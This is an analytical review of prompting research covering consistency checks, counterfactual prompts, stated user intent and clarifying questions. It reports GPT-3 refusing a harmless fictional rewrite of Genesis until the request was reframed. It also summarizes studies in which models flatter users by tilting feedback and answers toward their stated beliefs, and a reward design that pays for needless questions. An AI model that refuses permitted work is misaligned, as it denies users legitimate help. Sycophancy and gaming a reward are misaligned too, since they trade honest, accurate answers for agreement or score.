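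### Using sub-questions to find doubtful answers

Sub-questions can be useful even when they do not improve a model's answers. Madhwal and colleagues compared each model's direct answer with the answer it reached through sub-questions. If the two differed, the program replied "I don't know". Across nine models, checking for such disagreement detected wrong answers better than standard ways of estimating a model's uncertainty. The rationale is that a model tends to repeat facts it has learned well, while its invented answers vary from one attempt to the next.

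One of their measures overstates the signal. Among correct direct answers, they divide the number that agree with the sub-question answers by the number that disagree, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro this ratio sometimes exceeded 50. But even if agreement were unrelated to correctness, a model whose two answers agreed 90 percent of the time would have a ratio of 9. The comparison with other ways of detecting errors is better evidence because it also includes wrong answers.

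Like cross-examination by a second model, the method cannot catch a mistake that the model makes consistently. It also needs sound sub-questions, which in this experiment a strong model wrote and a human checked. If the model wrote its own sub-questions, some disagreements would arise because it divided the question badly, not because it lacked knowledge.

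## What do "what if" prompts change?

"What if" prompts helped some older models judge right and wrong, but they made GPT-4 less accurate on the same test. Recent models usually reason correctly about an altered world when the question states all of that world's rules, but they leave gaps when they have to supply the rules themselves. The argument for using these prompts in writing is based on examples.

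People use counterfactual prompts for three purposes:

- To improve a judgment. Before deciding whether a shopkeeper was wrong to raise prices the night before a sale, a model asks itself what customers would have done if they had known.
- To get ideas. A novelist asks what would happen in a town where nobody could ever change a price.
- To test reasoning. An examiner asks what the $80 shirt would have cost originally if the discount had been 30 percent, and checks that the model answers about $114.

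A model that passes the examiner's test may still write a dull story or misjudge the shopkeeper, so each use needs its own evidence.

### Thought experiments about right and wrong

Ma, Mishra and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Do a Thought Experiment*, used counterfactual questions to improve a model's moral judgments. They tested the method on Moral Scenarios, a part of the MMLU benchmark that many models did badly on. Each question describes two unrelated acts and asks whether each is clearly wrong by ordinary American standards of 2020. In one question, the narrator drives very fast, first on a racetrack and then in the suburbs, and the correct answer is "Not wrong, Wrong". GPT-3 had scored 25 percent, the same as guessing among the four options.

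Their method, thought experiments prompting, has five steps:

1. The program shows the model the two scenarios without the answer options and asks it to "pose as many detailed moral counterfactual questions as you can".
2. The model answers its own questions, discusses what they imply morally and points out any conflict.
3. The model summarizes whether the narrator did something wrong, and why. It does this five times.
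4. The model chooses the summary that it considers best.
5. The program shows the model the chosen summary and the answer options, and the model picks one.

In one example, the narrator hides his grandfather's teeth because the old man loves steak, and also pushes small children on a swing. The model generated a question about what would happen if the narrator didn't hide the teeth, and answered that the grandfather would eat the steak. It generated another about what harm might come to the teeth, and answered that they might get lost. Four of its five summaries covered both acts, but in step 4 it selected the one that mentions only the teeth.

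Ma and colleagues ran every test on Flan-PaLM 540B, a Google model. The table shows percentage accuracy.

| Prompt | One answer | Majority of five answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 57.09 | 53.97 |
| Chain-of-thought | 53.18 | 50.00 |
| Thought experiments | 66.15 | 66.26 |
| Plain, with five examples | 68.04 | 64.25 |
| Chain-of-thought, with five examples | 75.31 | 78.55 |
| Thought experiments, with five examples | 72.74 | 80.45 |

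The published gain of "9-16%" is in percentage points and comes from prompts that contained no examples. The method beat the best alternative, a plain prompt with one answer, by 9 points and the worst, a majority vote over chain-of-thought answers, by 16. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered accuracy by about 4 points.

A question counts as correct only if the model judges both acts correctly, which makes the scores look low. If mistakes on the two acts are independent, a score of 57 percent corresponds to about 76 percent accuracy on single acts, and 66 percent to about 81 percent.

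Counterfactuals contributed little to the highest score, 80 percent. Ma and colleagues reached that score by adding five worked examples with reasoning they wrote themselves. Chain-of-thought prompting reached 78.55 percent using the same five questions with ordinary reasoning, and it did better than thought experiments when each method gave a single answer.

### Did the counterfactuals cause the gain?

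Ma and colleagues did not test a version with the same steps but without the counterfactual questions, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of the questions from that of the steps. Their method also samples five responses at each step, or up to 25 in all, while the alternatives used one or five. More sampling alone is an unlikely explanation, because a majority vote lowered the scores of both alternatives when there were no examples, but the extra steps are harder to rule out.

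Another of their examples suggests an explanation that doesn't involve counterfactuals. The narrator writes answers on a test and, separately, cuts many children's hair. Neither act is wrong. With chain-of-thought prompting, all five of the model's responses were incorrect, but in two of them the model made a correct judgment and then picked an option that contradicted it. In one, it said that neither act was wrong and picked "Wrong, Not wrong". In the other, it said that the haircuts were fine and picked the option that condemned them. The last step of thought experiments prompting rewords the options as full statements, such as "Scenario 1 is wrong, Scenario 2 is not wrong", which could prevent this mistake without any "what if" question.

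With thought experiments prompting, the model generated questions about why the narrator had cut the children's hair and whether the children were happy with the result. These were requests for missing facts, not counterfactuals. The model then made up answers in which the narrator was a salon hairdresser and the children liked their hair. It reached the right verdict, but it would probably have condemned the narrator if it had made up unhappy children.

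An independent test found that the method can reduce accuracy. In *Skin-in-the-Game*, Sel, Shanmugasundaram and colleagues (2024) compared it with their own method on 400 Moral Scenarios questions. Their method also has several steps, in which the model considers who is affected, the narrator's motives, how each person would experience the act, and the best and worst outcomes. The model is never prompted to consider what would have happened if the narrator had acted differently. The table shows percentage accuracy for three of the seven models they tested.

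| Prompt | Mistral 7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 38 | 42 | 78 |
| Chain-of-thought | 37 | 52 | 80 |
| Thought experiments | 50 | 54 | 60 |
| Skin-in-the-Game | 58 | 71 | 86 |

Thought experiments raised the scores of the two weaker models by 12 points each and lowered GPT-4's by 18 points, or 72 questions. The models' initial accuracy helps explain the difference. As with cross-examination, a model gains only if the method corrects more wrong answers than it spoils right ones. GPT-4 was right 78 percent of the time at first, so the method had to correct its wrong answers at more than 3.5 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones. Mistral 7B was right less often at first, so a ratio of about 0.6 was enough.

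Imagining harms may be one way that models turn right answers into wrong ones. When Sel and colleagues had people classify the mistakes that remained under their method, 31 percent came from overestimating the chance of a bad outcome and 28 percent from unsupported assumptions. A prompt that asks for as many hypothetical questions as possible encourages both kinds of mistake.

The better results of Skin-in-the-Game show that a series of questions can help without counterfactuals about the act itself. Accuracy also depended on how the program delivered the questions. It was 71 percent when they were asked in separate turns but only 20 percent, worse than guessing, when they were put in a single prompt. Sel and colleagues were testing their own method against a rival, so the size of its lead should be treated with some caution. On Moral Stories, another of their tests, thought experiments raised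 GPT-4's accuracy from 84 to 91 percent, so the method does not always hurt a strong model.

*ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) tested a thought-experiment prompt on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. Across three tests of moral judgment, it did significantly worse than plan-and-solve prompting and than chain-of-thought prompting with five examples. The examples came from the same datasets as the test questions, which favored prompts with examples, but plan-and-solve had none. The thought-experiment prompt and a self-correction prompt often used more than 2,500 tokens per question, and sometimes about 13,000, while plan-and-solve used 642 with GPT-4.1. Because these two prompts used so many tokens, Thomas and colleagues ran them on only 50 to 100 questions per model from one of the tests.

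The same thought-experiment prompt did well when Thomas and colleagues sent the models disguised harmful requests. Using it, GPT-4.1 complied with 16 percent of them, compared with 30 percent under the next best of the ten prompts, and wrongly refused only 4 percent of harmless requests. Thinking through consequences may help a model recognize a dangerous request even if it doesn't help with everyday moral questions.

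Moral Scenarios is still fairly hard for newer models, at least the smaller ones. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) reports 46 percent for both Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini with a basic prompt. In *Thinking Inertia* (2026), Qwen3-4B scored 61.2 percent, more than Flan-PaLM did with a plain prompt, although Flan-PaLM has over a hundred times as many parameters. Qwen3-32B scored between 58.2 and 73.0 percent depending on its thinking mode, a difference of 14.8 points, compared with the 9 points that thought experiments added for Flan-PaLM.

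Extra reasoning also no longer reliably hurts on this task. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that slow rather than fast answering raised the accuracy of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model from 43 to 49 percent, but made almost no difference to the smallest Gemma. None of these models is among the strongest of 2026. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), a stronger model, GPT-5, judged all of 100 questions from Moral Stories correctly, so no prompt could improve its accuracy on them.

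### Working out an altered world from stated rules

A "what if" question is useful only if the model can work out the answer. *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,200 yes-or-no questions about chains of five to nine events. The events have nonsense names, so a model cannot rely on what it knows about the world. Some questions change one event, others change several, and some add an observation or a common cause. Half the answers are yes, so guessing scores 50 percent.

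In one question, Nuv causes Splee, Blen and Druk, and further rules connect Druk to an event called Wrox. The question is whether Wrox would occur without Nuv and Splee. The table compares the correct value at each step with the value in one model's answer.

| Event | Rule | Does it occur? | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Druk | Occurs if Nuv does | No | No |
| Plog | Occurs if Druk does not | Yes | No |
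| Skrim | Occurs if Plog does | Yes | No |
| Zimb | Occurs if Skrim or Druk does | Yes | No |
| Yurd | Occurs if Zimb does | Yes | No |
| Wrox | Occurs if Yurd does | Yes | No |

The model dropped the word "not" from the rule for Plog. It had drawn the rules as a diagram with a plain arrow from Druk to Plog, and then took the arrow to mean that no Druk implies no Plog. Every later value followed from that mistake. Wrox would occur with Nuv as well, because Druk would then cause Zimb directly. A model that assumes that removing the first cause removes the last effect will therefore get the question wrong.

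Chen and colleagues tested ten models. With a plain prompt, nine scored between 39.8 and 52.8 percent, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 68.0 percent. GPT-4o mini gave the same answer to every question in four of the five categories. Two doctoral students who knew the subject answered 200 of the questions in four hours and averaged 97.75 percent.

The failed answer about Wrox came from a prompt called CausalCoT, which has the model draw the diagram and put the question in formal notation before calculating. The prompt raised GPT-4o's score from 52.8 to 75.8 percent. In a sample of the mistakes models made with it, 86 percent occurred during the calculation, as in the Wrox example.

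Chen and colleagues then designed a prompt, CoIn, that makes the model write out each rule, including any "not" or "or", apply the change, work forward one event at a time and check the results against the rules. With CoIn, GPT-4o scored 89.4 percent. On problems with several changes at once, like the Wrox question, it was correct 90 percent of the time. The prompt also contained worked examples, which may account for part of the gain.

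Newer models have closed much of the gap. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested six of them on CounterBench, and the models scored between 76.7 and 85.7 percent. These scores are far above the plain-prompt scores of 2025, but still below those of the doctoral students and of GPT-4o with CoIn.

### Open-ended "what if" questions

Real "what if" questions seldom come with a list of rules. Wang and colleagues therefore built WhatIfBench, a set of 220 questions adapted from websites such as *xkcd What If* and an alternate-history forum. One asks what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on, and another what would have happened if American women had flown in combat in the Second World War. There is no single correct outcome, so the score depends on the explanation, and it has two halves:

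- For the process score, GPT-5.4 breaks the answer into claims, finds the causal links between them and decides whether the answer explicitly supports each link. The score is the share of links that pass.
- For the rubric score, GPT-5.4 rates the answer from 1 to 10 on several criteria written for that question, such as staying with the premise and explaining mechanisms.

The final score is the average of the two on a scale of 100.

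| Model | Process | Rubric | Final | CounterBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.9 | 63.3 | 64.6 | 83.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.4 | 54.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.4 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.8 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.1 | 46.5 | 52.3 | 76.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.1 | 49.9 | 52.0 | 80.0 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro came first on CounterBench and fourth on WhatIfBench. Across the six models, the rank correlation between the two tests is only 0.2, where 1 would mean the same order, but six models are too few to measure it well. Following stated rules and supplying plausible ones appear to be different skills.

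Wang and colleagues classified the failures in answers that scored below 60. An answer could have several:

- Causal gaps, where the answer jumps to a consequence without the steps that lead to it, were the most common failure for every model. They appeared in 49 percent of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 70 percent of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's.
- Fragmented chains, which break off before reaching the long-term consequences, appeared in 37 to 55 percent.
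- Drift from the premise, for example by slipping back into real history, appeared in 15 percent of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 30 to 39 percent of the other models'.

The answer to the question about women pilots predicted a modest military benefit and a larger effect on women's rights after the war. It scored 5 out of 10. Its lowest mark, a 3, was for not explaining what earlier change would have led the United States to allow women into combat. The criticism is fair in one respect, because the consequences depend on the cause. If attitudes had softened decades earlier, women pilots would have caused less controversy than if a sudden shortage had forced the army to accept them. But the change was a premise of the question, and the prompt called only for a careful and direct answer. The rubric also gave credit for a comparison with Soviet women pilots, which nobody had requested.

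A final score of 65 therefore doesn't mean that 65 percent of an answer is right. Wang and colleagues told the judge to choose the lower mark when in doubt, and they did not report how well human experts would score. The process half of the score measures whether an answer states its causal links clearly, so a false link can pass if it is clearly stated. Human checkers also found that about 8 to 11 percent of the links GPT-5.4 extracted were faulty, which may explain some of the failures. The ranking is more trustworthy than the scores, since Claude Sonnet 5 put the six models in the same order when it replaced GPT-5.4 as judge.

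Special prompts barely helped with these questions. CausalCoT raised GPT-5.5's final score by 2.6 points, CoIn by 1.4, and a request for a shorter answer by 1.0. CoIn had added 37 points to GPT-4o's score on CounterBench, where the hard part was keeping track of rules given in the question. But CoIn cannot specify which rules to use for a question about the history of women in the air force.

### "What if" prompts for writing

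Chang suggests that writers who want new plots ask questions such as "what if the main character had not fallen in love?" A writer can ask for several versions and continue the best one. Chang had GPT-3 rewrite chapters of two classic Chinese novels, *Outlaws of the Marsh* and *Dream of the Red Chamber*, as well as the story of Adam and Eve. GPT-3 at first refused, then wrote a version of Genesis in which Eve turns the serpent down, God rewards the couple and the garden stays perfect forever.

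Chang calls the results interesting, but he didn't compare them with stories from any other prompt. The new Genesis is also weak support for the technique. He wanted plots that "turn and twist in unexpected ways", and this one has no conflict left once the serpent leaves. He accepts that many suggestions will be useless and argues that a few good ones are enough. That is a reasonable standard for brainstorming. A fair test would be to collect equal numbers of ideas from "what if" prompts and plain requests, then have readers rate the best of each without knowing which prompt produced them.

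There seems to be no controlled test of "what if" prompts. *Assessing and Understanding Creativity in Large Language Models* (2024), the closest study, compared a basic prompt with two kinds of added instructions and with chain-of-thought prompting. The added instructions raised creativity scores on every task except inventing unusual uses for objects, and chain-of-thought prompting raised them on three tasks. Since the benefit of these prompts varied by task, success with one story would be a poor guide to how "what if" prompts affect other tasks.

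The evidence that "what if" prompts help with critical writing is no better. CRIT's counterfactual step is meant to make students reconsider an argument, but Chang did not test whether it does. The closest result is in *LLM-as-an-Investigator*, which reports a benefit from counterfactual critique. That system diagnoses problems, so the result supports using "what if" questions to find the cause of a fault more than using them to improve an essay.

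## How does a user's stated purpose change the answer?

A model can often give a more useful answer when the user states their purpose, because the same request can serve several purposes. Controlled evidence supports this but is limited. Telling a model what the user believes or hopes to hear is riskier, since the model then tends to agree with the user. If the user doesn't state a purpose, the model can ask for it, but the models tested so far were often poor at choosing questions and using the replies.

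Stated intent is what the user says about the purpose of a request. The shopkeeper with a whole rack of shirts to reprice needs the rule of dividing each sale price by 0.8 as well as the $100, but needs only the $100 if it is for a single receipt.

### The Genesis dialogue

Chang remarks that GPT-3 did better when told the user's purpose before a dialogue began. The example in his paper is a conversation about Adam and Eve. He gave GPT-3 the opening of Genesis 3, changed the sixth verse so that Eve remembers God's order, and asked for a continuation from the start of her reply to the serpent. GPT-3 declined because the request was hypothetical and did not match the events of the Bible. Chang replied that this was a creative exercise that did not need to stick to the facts, and told GPT-3 to treat it as fiction-writing homework. GPT-3 then wrote six new verses.

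Chang calls this a "pre-dialogue warm-up", but he stated the purpose after the refusal, not before the dialogue. His second message also changed several things at once:

- It gave explicit permission to depart from the Bible, which dealt directly with GPT-3's reason for refusing.
- It named a genre, fiction.
- It gave a purpose, homework.
- It was a second attempt, and a model that refuses once may comply the next time by chance.

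Permission seems the most likely cause, but any of the four could explain the change. The dialogue also can't show that stating intent improves writing, because GPT-3 wrote a story only the second time, and there is no earlier one to compare it with.

A controlled test would start with, say, 50 requests to rewrite famous stories. Three sentences could accompany each request: "You need not follow the original", "Write it as fiction" and "This is for a writing class". Including or omitting each sentence gives eight versions of each request. The researcher would replace each omitted sentence with an irrelevant one of similar length, to keep the versions equally long. The researcher would then send every version 20 times, each time in a new conversation, and collect 8,000 replies.

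A researcher could separate the effects of permission, genre and purpose by comparing how often the model refuses with and without the sentence about each. Readers who did not know which version of the prompt had produced a story could then rate its quality. To measure the effect of a second attempt alone, the researcher would answer some refusals only with "Please try again".

### Measuring sensitivity to intent

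*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) offers a way to measure whether a model responds to what people want or to how they phrase it. A traveler might ask for the fastest way to Terminal B, or ask for shortcuts because the terminal is so far away. The model should answer both requests in much the same way, and its answer should change if the traveler wants a different terminal.

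"Intent" here means what the user is asking for, not the reason for asking. The method therefore doesn't test the effect of adding a purpose, but it does test how strongly a model reacts to wording. This matters because a model that reacts strongly may change its answer when the user states a purpose simply because the prompt has new words in it.

The method uses questions with numerical answers and splits the variation in those answers into three shares:

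IS = Var_I(E[v | I])

AS = E_I[Var_p(E[v | p])]

MU = E_I[E_p(Var(v | p))]

I is an intent, p is one wording of it, and v is an answer divided by the standard deviation of all the answers. E is the average, and Var is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. IS, or intent sensitivity, is how much the average answer changes from one intent to another. AS, or articulation sensitivity, is how much it changes between wordings of the same intent. MU, or model uncertainty, is the variation that remains when the model answers the same prompt again. These three shares of the variance add up to 1.

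Suppose someone asks a model how many shirts a small shop sells on a weekday and how many it sells on a Saturday. They word each question in two ways, and the model answers each version twice.

| Intent | Wording | Answers | Average for the wording | Average for the intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday | First | 8 and 16 | 12 | 15 |
| Weekday | Second | 14 and 22 | 18 | 15 |
| Saturday | First | 18 and 26 | 22 | 25 |
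| Saturday | Second | 24 and 32 | 28 | 25 |

The overall average is 20. Each intent's average differs from it by 5, which adds 5² = 25 to the variance. Each wording's average differs from its intent's average by 3, which adds 9, and each answer differs from its wording's average by 4, which adds 16. The total variance is 50, so IS is 25/50 = 0.50, AS is 0.18 and MU is 0.32.

Kunievsky and Evans also calculate two summary scores. The first, IS / (IS + AS), is the share of the prompt-explained variation that is due to intent, and it equals 0.74 here. The second, the Intent Comprehension Index, is the harmonic mean of the first score and IS, and it equals 0.60. The index is high only if the answers change a lot with the intent and little with the wording.

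The study tested five models on questions that call for an estimate, in transportation, personal finance, health, logistics and social planning. Each question had 12 intents and 10 wordings, and the researchers aimed for 25 answers from each model to each combination. The total of about 1.77 million answers implies 24 questions in each of the five areas. GPT-4.1 produced the wordings by translating each question through a chain of languages and back into English. Two people checked 200 of the results. One judged that 95 percent kept the original meaning, and the other 91 percent. Wordings that changed the meaning would make a model look more sensitive to wording than it is.

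Intent explained about 20 percent of the variation for Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, and about 50 percent for Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B. Gemma 3 12B scored nearly as well on the index as Llama 3.3 70B, so size alone did not determine the score. Intent accounted for a larger share of the explained variation in the two smaller Llamas, but only because most of their variation was random and neither intent nor wording affected them much.

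Three questions show how far the results can differ.

| Question | Intent | Wording | Randomness | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles crossing a bridge at various times (Llama 3B) | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Daily waiting time in various situations (Llama 70B) | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| Monthly hours a city department spends on an activity | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

In the last case, some wordings of a question about coordinating events led to answers of around 40 hours a month, and others led to answers well above 100. A user could not know that another phrasing would have more than doubled the estimate.

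For answers that are not numbers, a similar calculation replaces variance with entropy, a measure of unpredictability. Kunievsky and Evans applied it to loan decisions, where each intent was an applicant's profile. Llama 3.3 70B's decisions depended strongly on the profile but also noticeably on the prompt's wording, so paraphrasing the prompt could change the decision for the same applicant.

A high intent score doesn't mean the answers are right. If the model in the shirt example had swapped its weekday and Saturday answers, its scores would be the same. The scores also depend on the intents the researchers choose. A perfect model would have a low IS if all the questions had nearly the same answer. Comparing models on the same questions is therefore safer than relying on any single score.

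With a small change, the method could measure how a stated purpose affects the answer. A researcher would keep the question fixed, treat each purpose as an intent and phrase it in several ways. IS would then measure how much the answer changed with the purpose, and AS how much it changed with the phrasing.

### Adding the purpose to a request

Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, came closer to the comparison that Chang's example lacks. An implicature is something a speaker conveys without saying it, as when someone turns down an invitation by saying "I have a lot of work to do". The researchers wrote 30 messages whose purpose was at least partly implied: ten requests for information, ten requests for guidance and ten messages that mainly expressed a feeling. For example, "My laptop is slow and keeps crashing" counts as a request for guidance although it isn't phrased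 as one.

Five models answered every message with and without a short note defining that kind of message and its goal. Then 84 people rated some of the answers from 1 to 5, without seeing the two versions side by side. The table shows how much higher the average rating was with the note.

| What the user implied | Gain in relevance | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| A wish for information | 0.21 | 0.07 |
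| A wish for guidance | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| A feeling | 0.36 | 0.33 |

The overall gains are unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences between the three kinds of message could be. The note would plausibly help least with requests for information, since a model that explains things by default already does what those users want, while someone who says "I feel so relieved today" wants a different kind of reply.

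In a follow-up, 29 new participants saw ten pairs of answers side by side and preferred the one written with the note in 67.6 percent of 290 choices. This figure probably exaggerates the usual preference, because Hota and Jokinen drew the ten pairs from those whose earlier ratings had differed by more than 2 points. They also tested significance as if the 290 choices were independent, although everyone judged the same ten pairs.

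The experiment had no control with an irrelevant note of the same length, so some of the gain may come from extra instructions of any kind. The models tested, which included GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are also old, and newer ones may need less help with unstated purposes.

The researchers decided which note to attach. When Hota and Jokinen asked models to classify the messages themselves, GPT-4o agreed with the most common human answer on 26 of 30. GPT-3.5 agreed on 10, the number expected from guessing among three options. People often disagreed with one another too. On one message, the most popular category got only 43 percent of the votes. Users know their purpose and can remove this uncertainty by stating it in a sentence.

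*Intent Signal Theory* (Peng, 2026) explains why a model cannot always infer a user's purpose. It divides the details of a request into public ones, which a model can guess because most users want the same thing, and private ones, which it can't. In Peng's example, a user asks for a competitive analysis of "our product" and the model writes a polished report about the consumer market, but the user sells to large companies and has particular criteria in mind.

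Each detail i has a weight w for its importance, and the weights add up to 1. If m is 1 for details in the prompt and 0 for those left out, the share of the intent missing from the prompt is

L = 1 − Σ wᵢmᵢ

Suppose the shopkeeper wants a sign for a sale. The product has a weight of 0.4, the discount 0.3, the audience 0.2 and the tone 0.1. A prompt that mentions only the product and discount has a loss of 0.3. The model can still choose the right audience and tone by luck, or because they are the usual ones.

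Peng then applies the data processing inequality, the theorem behind Shin's argument about debates, to these private details. If neither the prompt nor the model's training contains such a detail, the model can only substitute something generic. This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, but it usefully shows that a better model will guess more of the common details and still can't determine which customers a particular shopkeeper has in mind. The theorem applies only to a single exchange without memory or retrieved documents, so it doesn't cover conversations that include clarifying questions from the model.

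Missing details can be hard to notice in a finished answer. An answer with a section on customers can look complete even if it describes the wrong customers. Peng summarizes a companion study in which another model graded how well outputs met the user's goal. In Chinese, 25.7 percent of outputs got full marks while reproducing less than 80 percent of the weighted details the user had intended. In English, 58.6 percent did. When people rated a sample, they gave such outputs an average of 3.12, compared with 5 from the model.

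The companion studies also found that outputs matched users' goals better when the prompts spelled out what, why, who, when, where, how, how much and what tone. One covers 540 outputs from three Chinese models, and another 2,160 outputs in three languages. These results support giving more detail, but they don't show what the "why" contributes, because the prompts added it together with the other items. A test of that would remove only the reason.

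### Stating a belief or a hoped-for answer

Models often follow a user's stated belief, which suggests what the answer might say, whereas a stated purpose specifies what the answer should do. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) asked five assistants to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to math problems. Feedback on the same text was more favorable when the user claimed to like it and less favorable when the user claimed to dislike it. On factual questions, accuracy fell by up to 27 percent when the user said they thought a wrong answer was correct but were not sure.

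This is a different situation from a challenge after the model has answered, but the same tendency towards agreement appears in both.

The grammar of a request also affects the answer. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois et al., 2026) found that models were much more sycophantic after statements than after questions on the same matters. The effect grew as the user sounded more certain, and it was stronger when the user stated a view in the first person, as in "I believe". Having the model turn the statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic.

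For the shopkeeper, "Was the original price $96?" is therefore safer than "I'm sure the original price was $96". An open question, "What was the original price?", is even safer because it names no answer. Whether or not questions make the model think harder, they can request a judgment without revealing which one the user would like.

A stated purpose can reveal the answer a user hopes for. A shopkeeper might write, "I need to convince my business partner that the sale made money. Did it?" The first sentence usefully identifies the audience, but it also shows which answer would be welcome. To keep the purpose from influencing the answer, the shopkeeper can first ask only whether the sale made money, then state the purpose in a separate conversation when asking for help with the presentation.

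Stated purposes can also be false, and a model usually cannot check them.

### What developers want

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to read a request neither too literally nor too freely. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from. Someone who asks for better flow in an essay probably doesn't want its content rewritten.

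The constitution also covers the deeper goal behind a request. A programmer who asks for help with one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, though it need not fix them.

Anthropic judges a user's reliance on Claude by whether the user would endorse it on reflection. Many people who ask for code don't want to learn to write it, so Claude can simply supply it. But if a user has said they want to improve their own skills, the same complete answer can be unhelpful. The case is harder when a learner states one purpose at the start and later demands the answer.

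In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around faithfulness to human intent. Under the Spec, instructions are normally the best evidence of what a person values, and models should use judgment where the instructions don't cover a situation. OpenAI's fixed limits still apply, whatever the user intends.

Both companies therefore want more than literal obedience, but neither lets the model freely replace the request with a better one. The documents describe training goals and are not evidence that the models meet them. When several plausible purposes call for different answers, the model still has to guess, cover them all or ask.

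### When the model has to ask

Asking reverses the roles of the earlier sections, since the model now questions the user to get information and not to teach. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *From Passive to Active Reasoning*, tested this skill with AR-Bench, a set of puzzles that a model cannot solve from the opening information alone. It has three kinds:

- In detective cases, the model questions five suspects to find a murderer.
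- In situation puzzles, it asks yes-or-no questions to explain a strange event, such as a letter from a woman dated a week after her funeral.
- In number guessing, it tries to find four different digits in the right order. After each guess, it learns how many digits are right and in the right place, and how many are right but misplaced.

The model had 25 rounds in each puzzle. GPT-4o found the number only 35 percent of the time, although a well-designed program never needs more than seven guesses. For the other two kinds of puzzle, Zhou and colleagues listed key questions whose answers together reveal the solution, and counted how many the model's conversation had answered. GPT-4o's conversations answered 44.0 percent of these questions in situation puzzles and 51.2 percent in detective cases. Undergraduates were far better at solving the puzzles.

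Later rounds helped less than earlier ones. Across models, the progress score rose by an average of 7.7 percent between rounds 5 and 10, but by 2.5 percent between rounds 20 and 25. Allowing 100 rounds raised Llama 3.1 70B's success at number guessing from 8 to 18 percent but had little effect on its final answers in the other puzzles.

Some of the questions were too vague to be useful. In detective cases, models often asked things like "Did you notice anything unusual?" In one successful case, a better question was whether a suspect had touched the candlestick used to kill the victim. Models also failed to use what they learned. In the number puzzles that GPT-4o got wrong, it misunderstood the feedback 61 percent of the time. Detailed human instructions on strategy did not improve the results.

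These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so AR-Bench is a poor guide to what the best current models can do. Its puzzles also have a fixed solution that somebody else knows, whereas a user's purpose can be less definite and may become clearer only as the user answers questions.

Models can learn to ask better questions. In *Socratic Students*, Ambati, Niu and colleagues (2025) let small "student" models ask up to five questions of a larger "teacher" model, which had instructions not to reveal the final answer. In training, the student wrote several possible questions at each turn. The program put each one to the teacher and checked how often the student could then solve the original problem. The question that led to the most success became the preferred example. This is a sensible way to rank questions because it measures how much the replies help the student, rather than how thoughtful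 the questions sound.

The table shows the average gain, in percentage points, over the same method without training. The measure is the chance that at least one of five attempts is right.

| Student model | Questions used in training | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | Its own | 7.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 7B | A stronger model's | 8.5 | 1.4 |
| Mistral 7B | Its own | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| Mistral 7B | A stronger model's | 10.9 | 7.2 |

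The trained students also matched the untrained students' final results in three fewer turns. Most of the total benefit came from having a teacher at all. Even without training or guidance, asking questions raised Qwen's mathematics score by 85 points. The gain was this large partly because Ambati and colleagues chose problems that the teacher could solve and the student mostly could not.

The students were asking for help with fully stated problems, not finding out what somebody wanted. In *Reasoning While Asking*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to handle incomplete requests. They call the usual fault "blind self-thinking", meaning that a model reasons at length without a fact it needs.

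The researchers trained the reasoning model in two stages. First, they looked for steps in written reasoning where the next-word predictions of the model that wrote it were least certain. Another model inserted a question and a user's reply at those points, and the researchers trained the reasoning model on the results. In the second stage, the reasoning model practised with a simulated user that had been given the real intent. It received a reward for a correct final answer and a bonus for helpful questions, which shrank as it asked more questions. With a limit of five questions, it received the full bonus if it asked one, half if it asked three and none if it asked five.

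As printed, the formula gives no bonus to a model that answers correctly without asking a question. A model could therefore get up to twice as much by asking one first, even if the request was clear. Only the helpfulness score, which another model assigns, discourages needless questions. In the tests, the trained model took between one and two turns with the user per task, while the ordinary conversational models took about four or five.

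The next table gives accuracy in mathematics, the share of programs that passed their tests, and BLEU, which measures how closely an edited document matches a reference text.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Document editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational model | 21.3 | 15.5 | 8.5 |
| The same, with a prompt to ask questions | 22.9 | 19.7 | 7.1 |
| Reasoning model before training | 15.2 | 9.1 | 34.9 |
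| After the first stage | 9.7 | 9.1 | 24.8 |
| After both stages, without a user's replies | 20.8 | 10.9 | 41.1 |
| After both stages, with a user's replies | 32.7 | 22.9 | 41.4 |

The 32.7 and 22.9 percent that the abstract presents as improvements are the final scores. The gains over the untrained reasoning model were 17.5 and 13.8 points. Simply prompting a conversational model to ask questions helped a little in mathematics and coding but made editing slightly worse.

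After the first stage of training, the model had learned to ask questions but did worse in mathematics and editing than before. It improved only after practice in which the outcome counted. The last two rows show that the user's replies added about 12 points in both mathematics and coding but almost nothing in document editing, where the gain must have come from the rest of the training.

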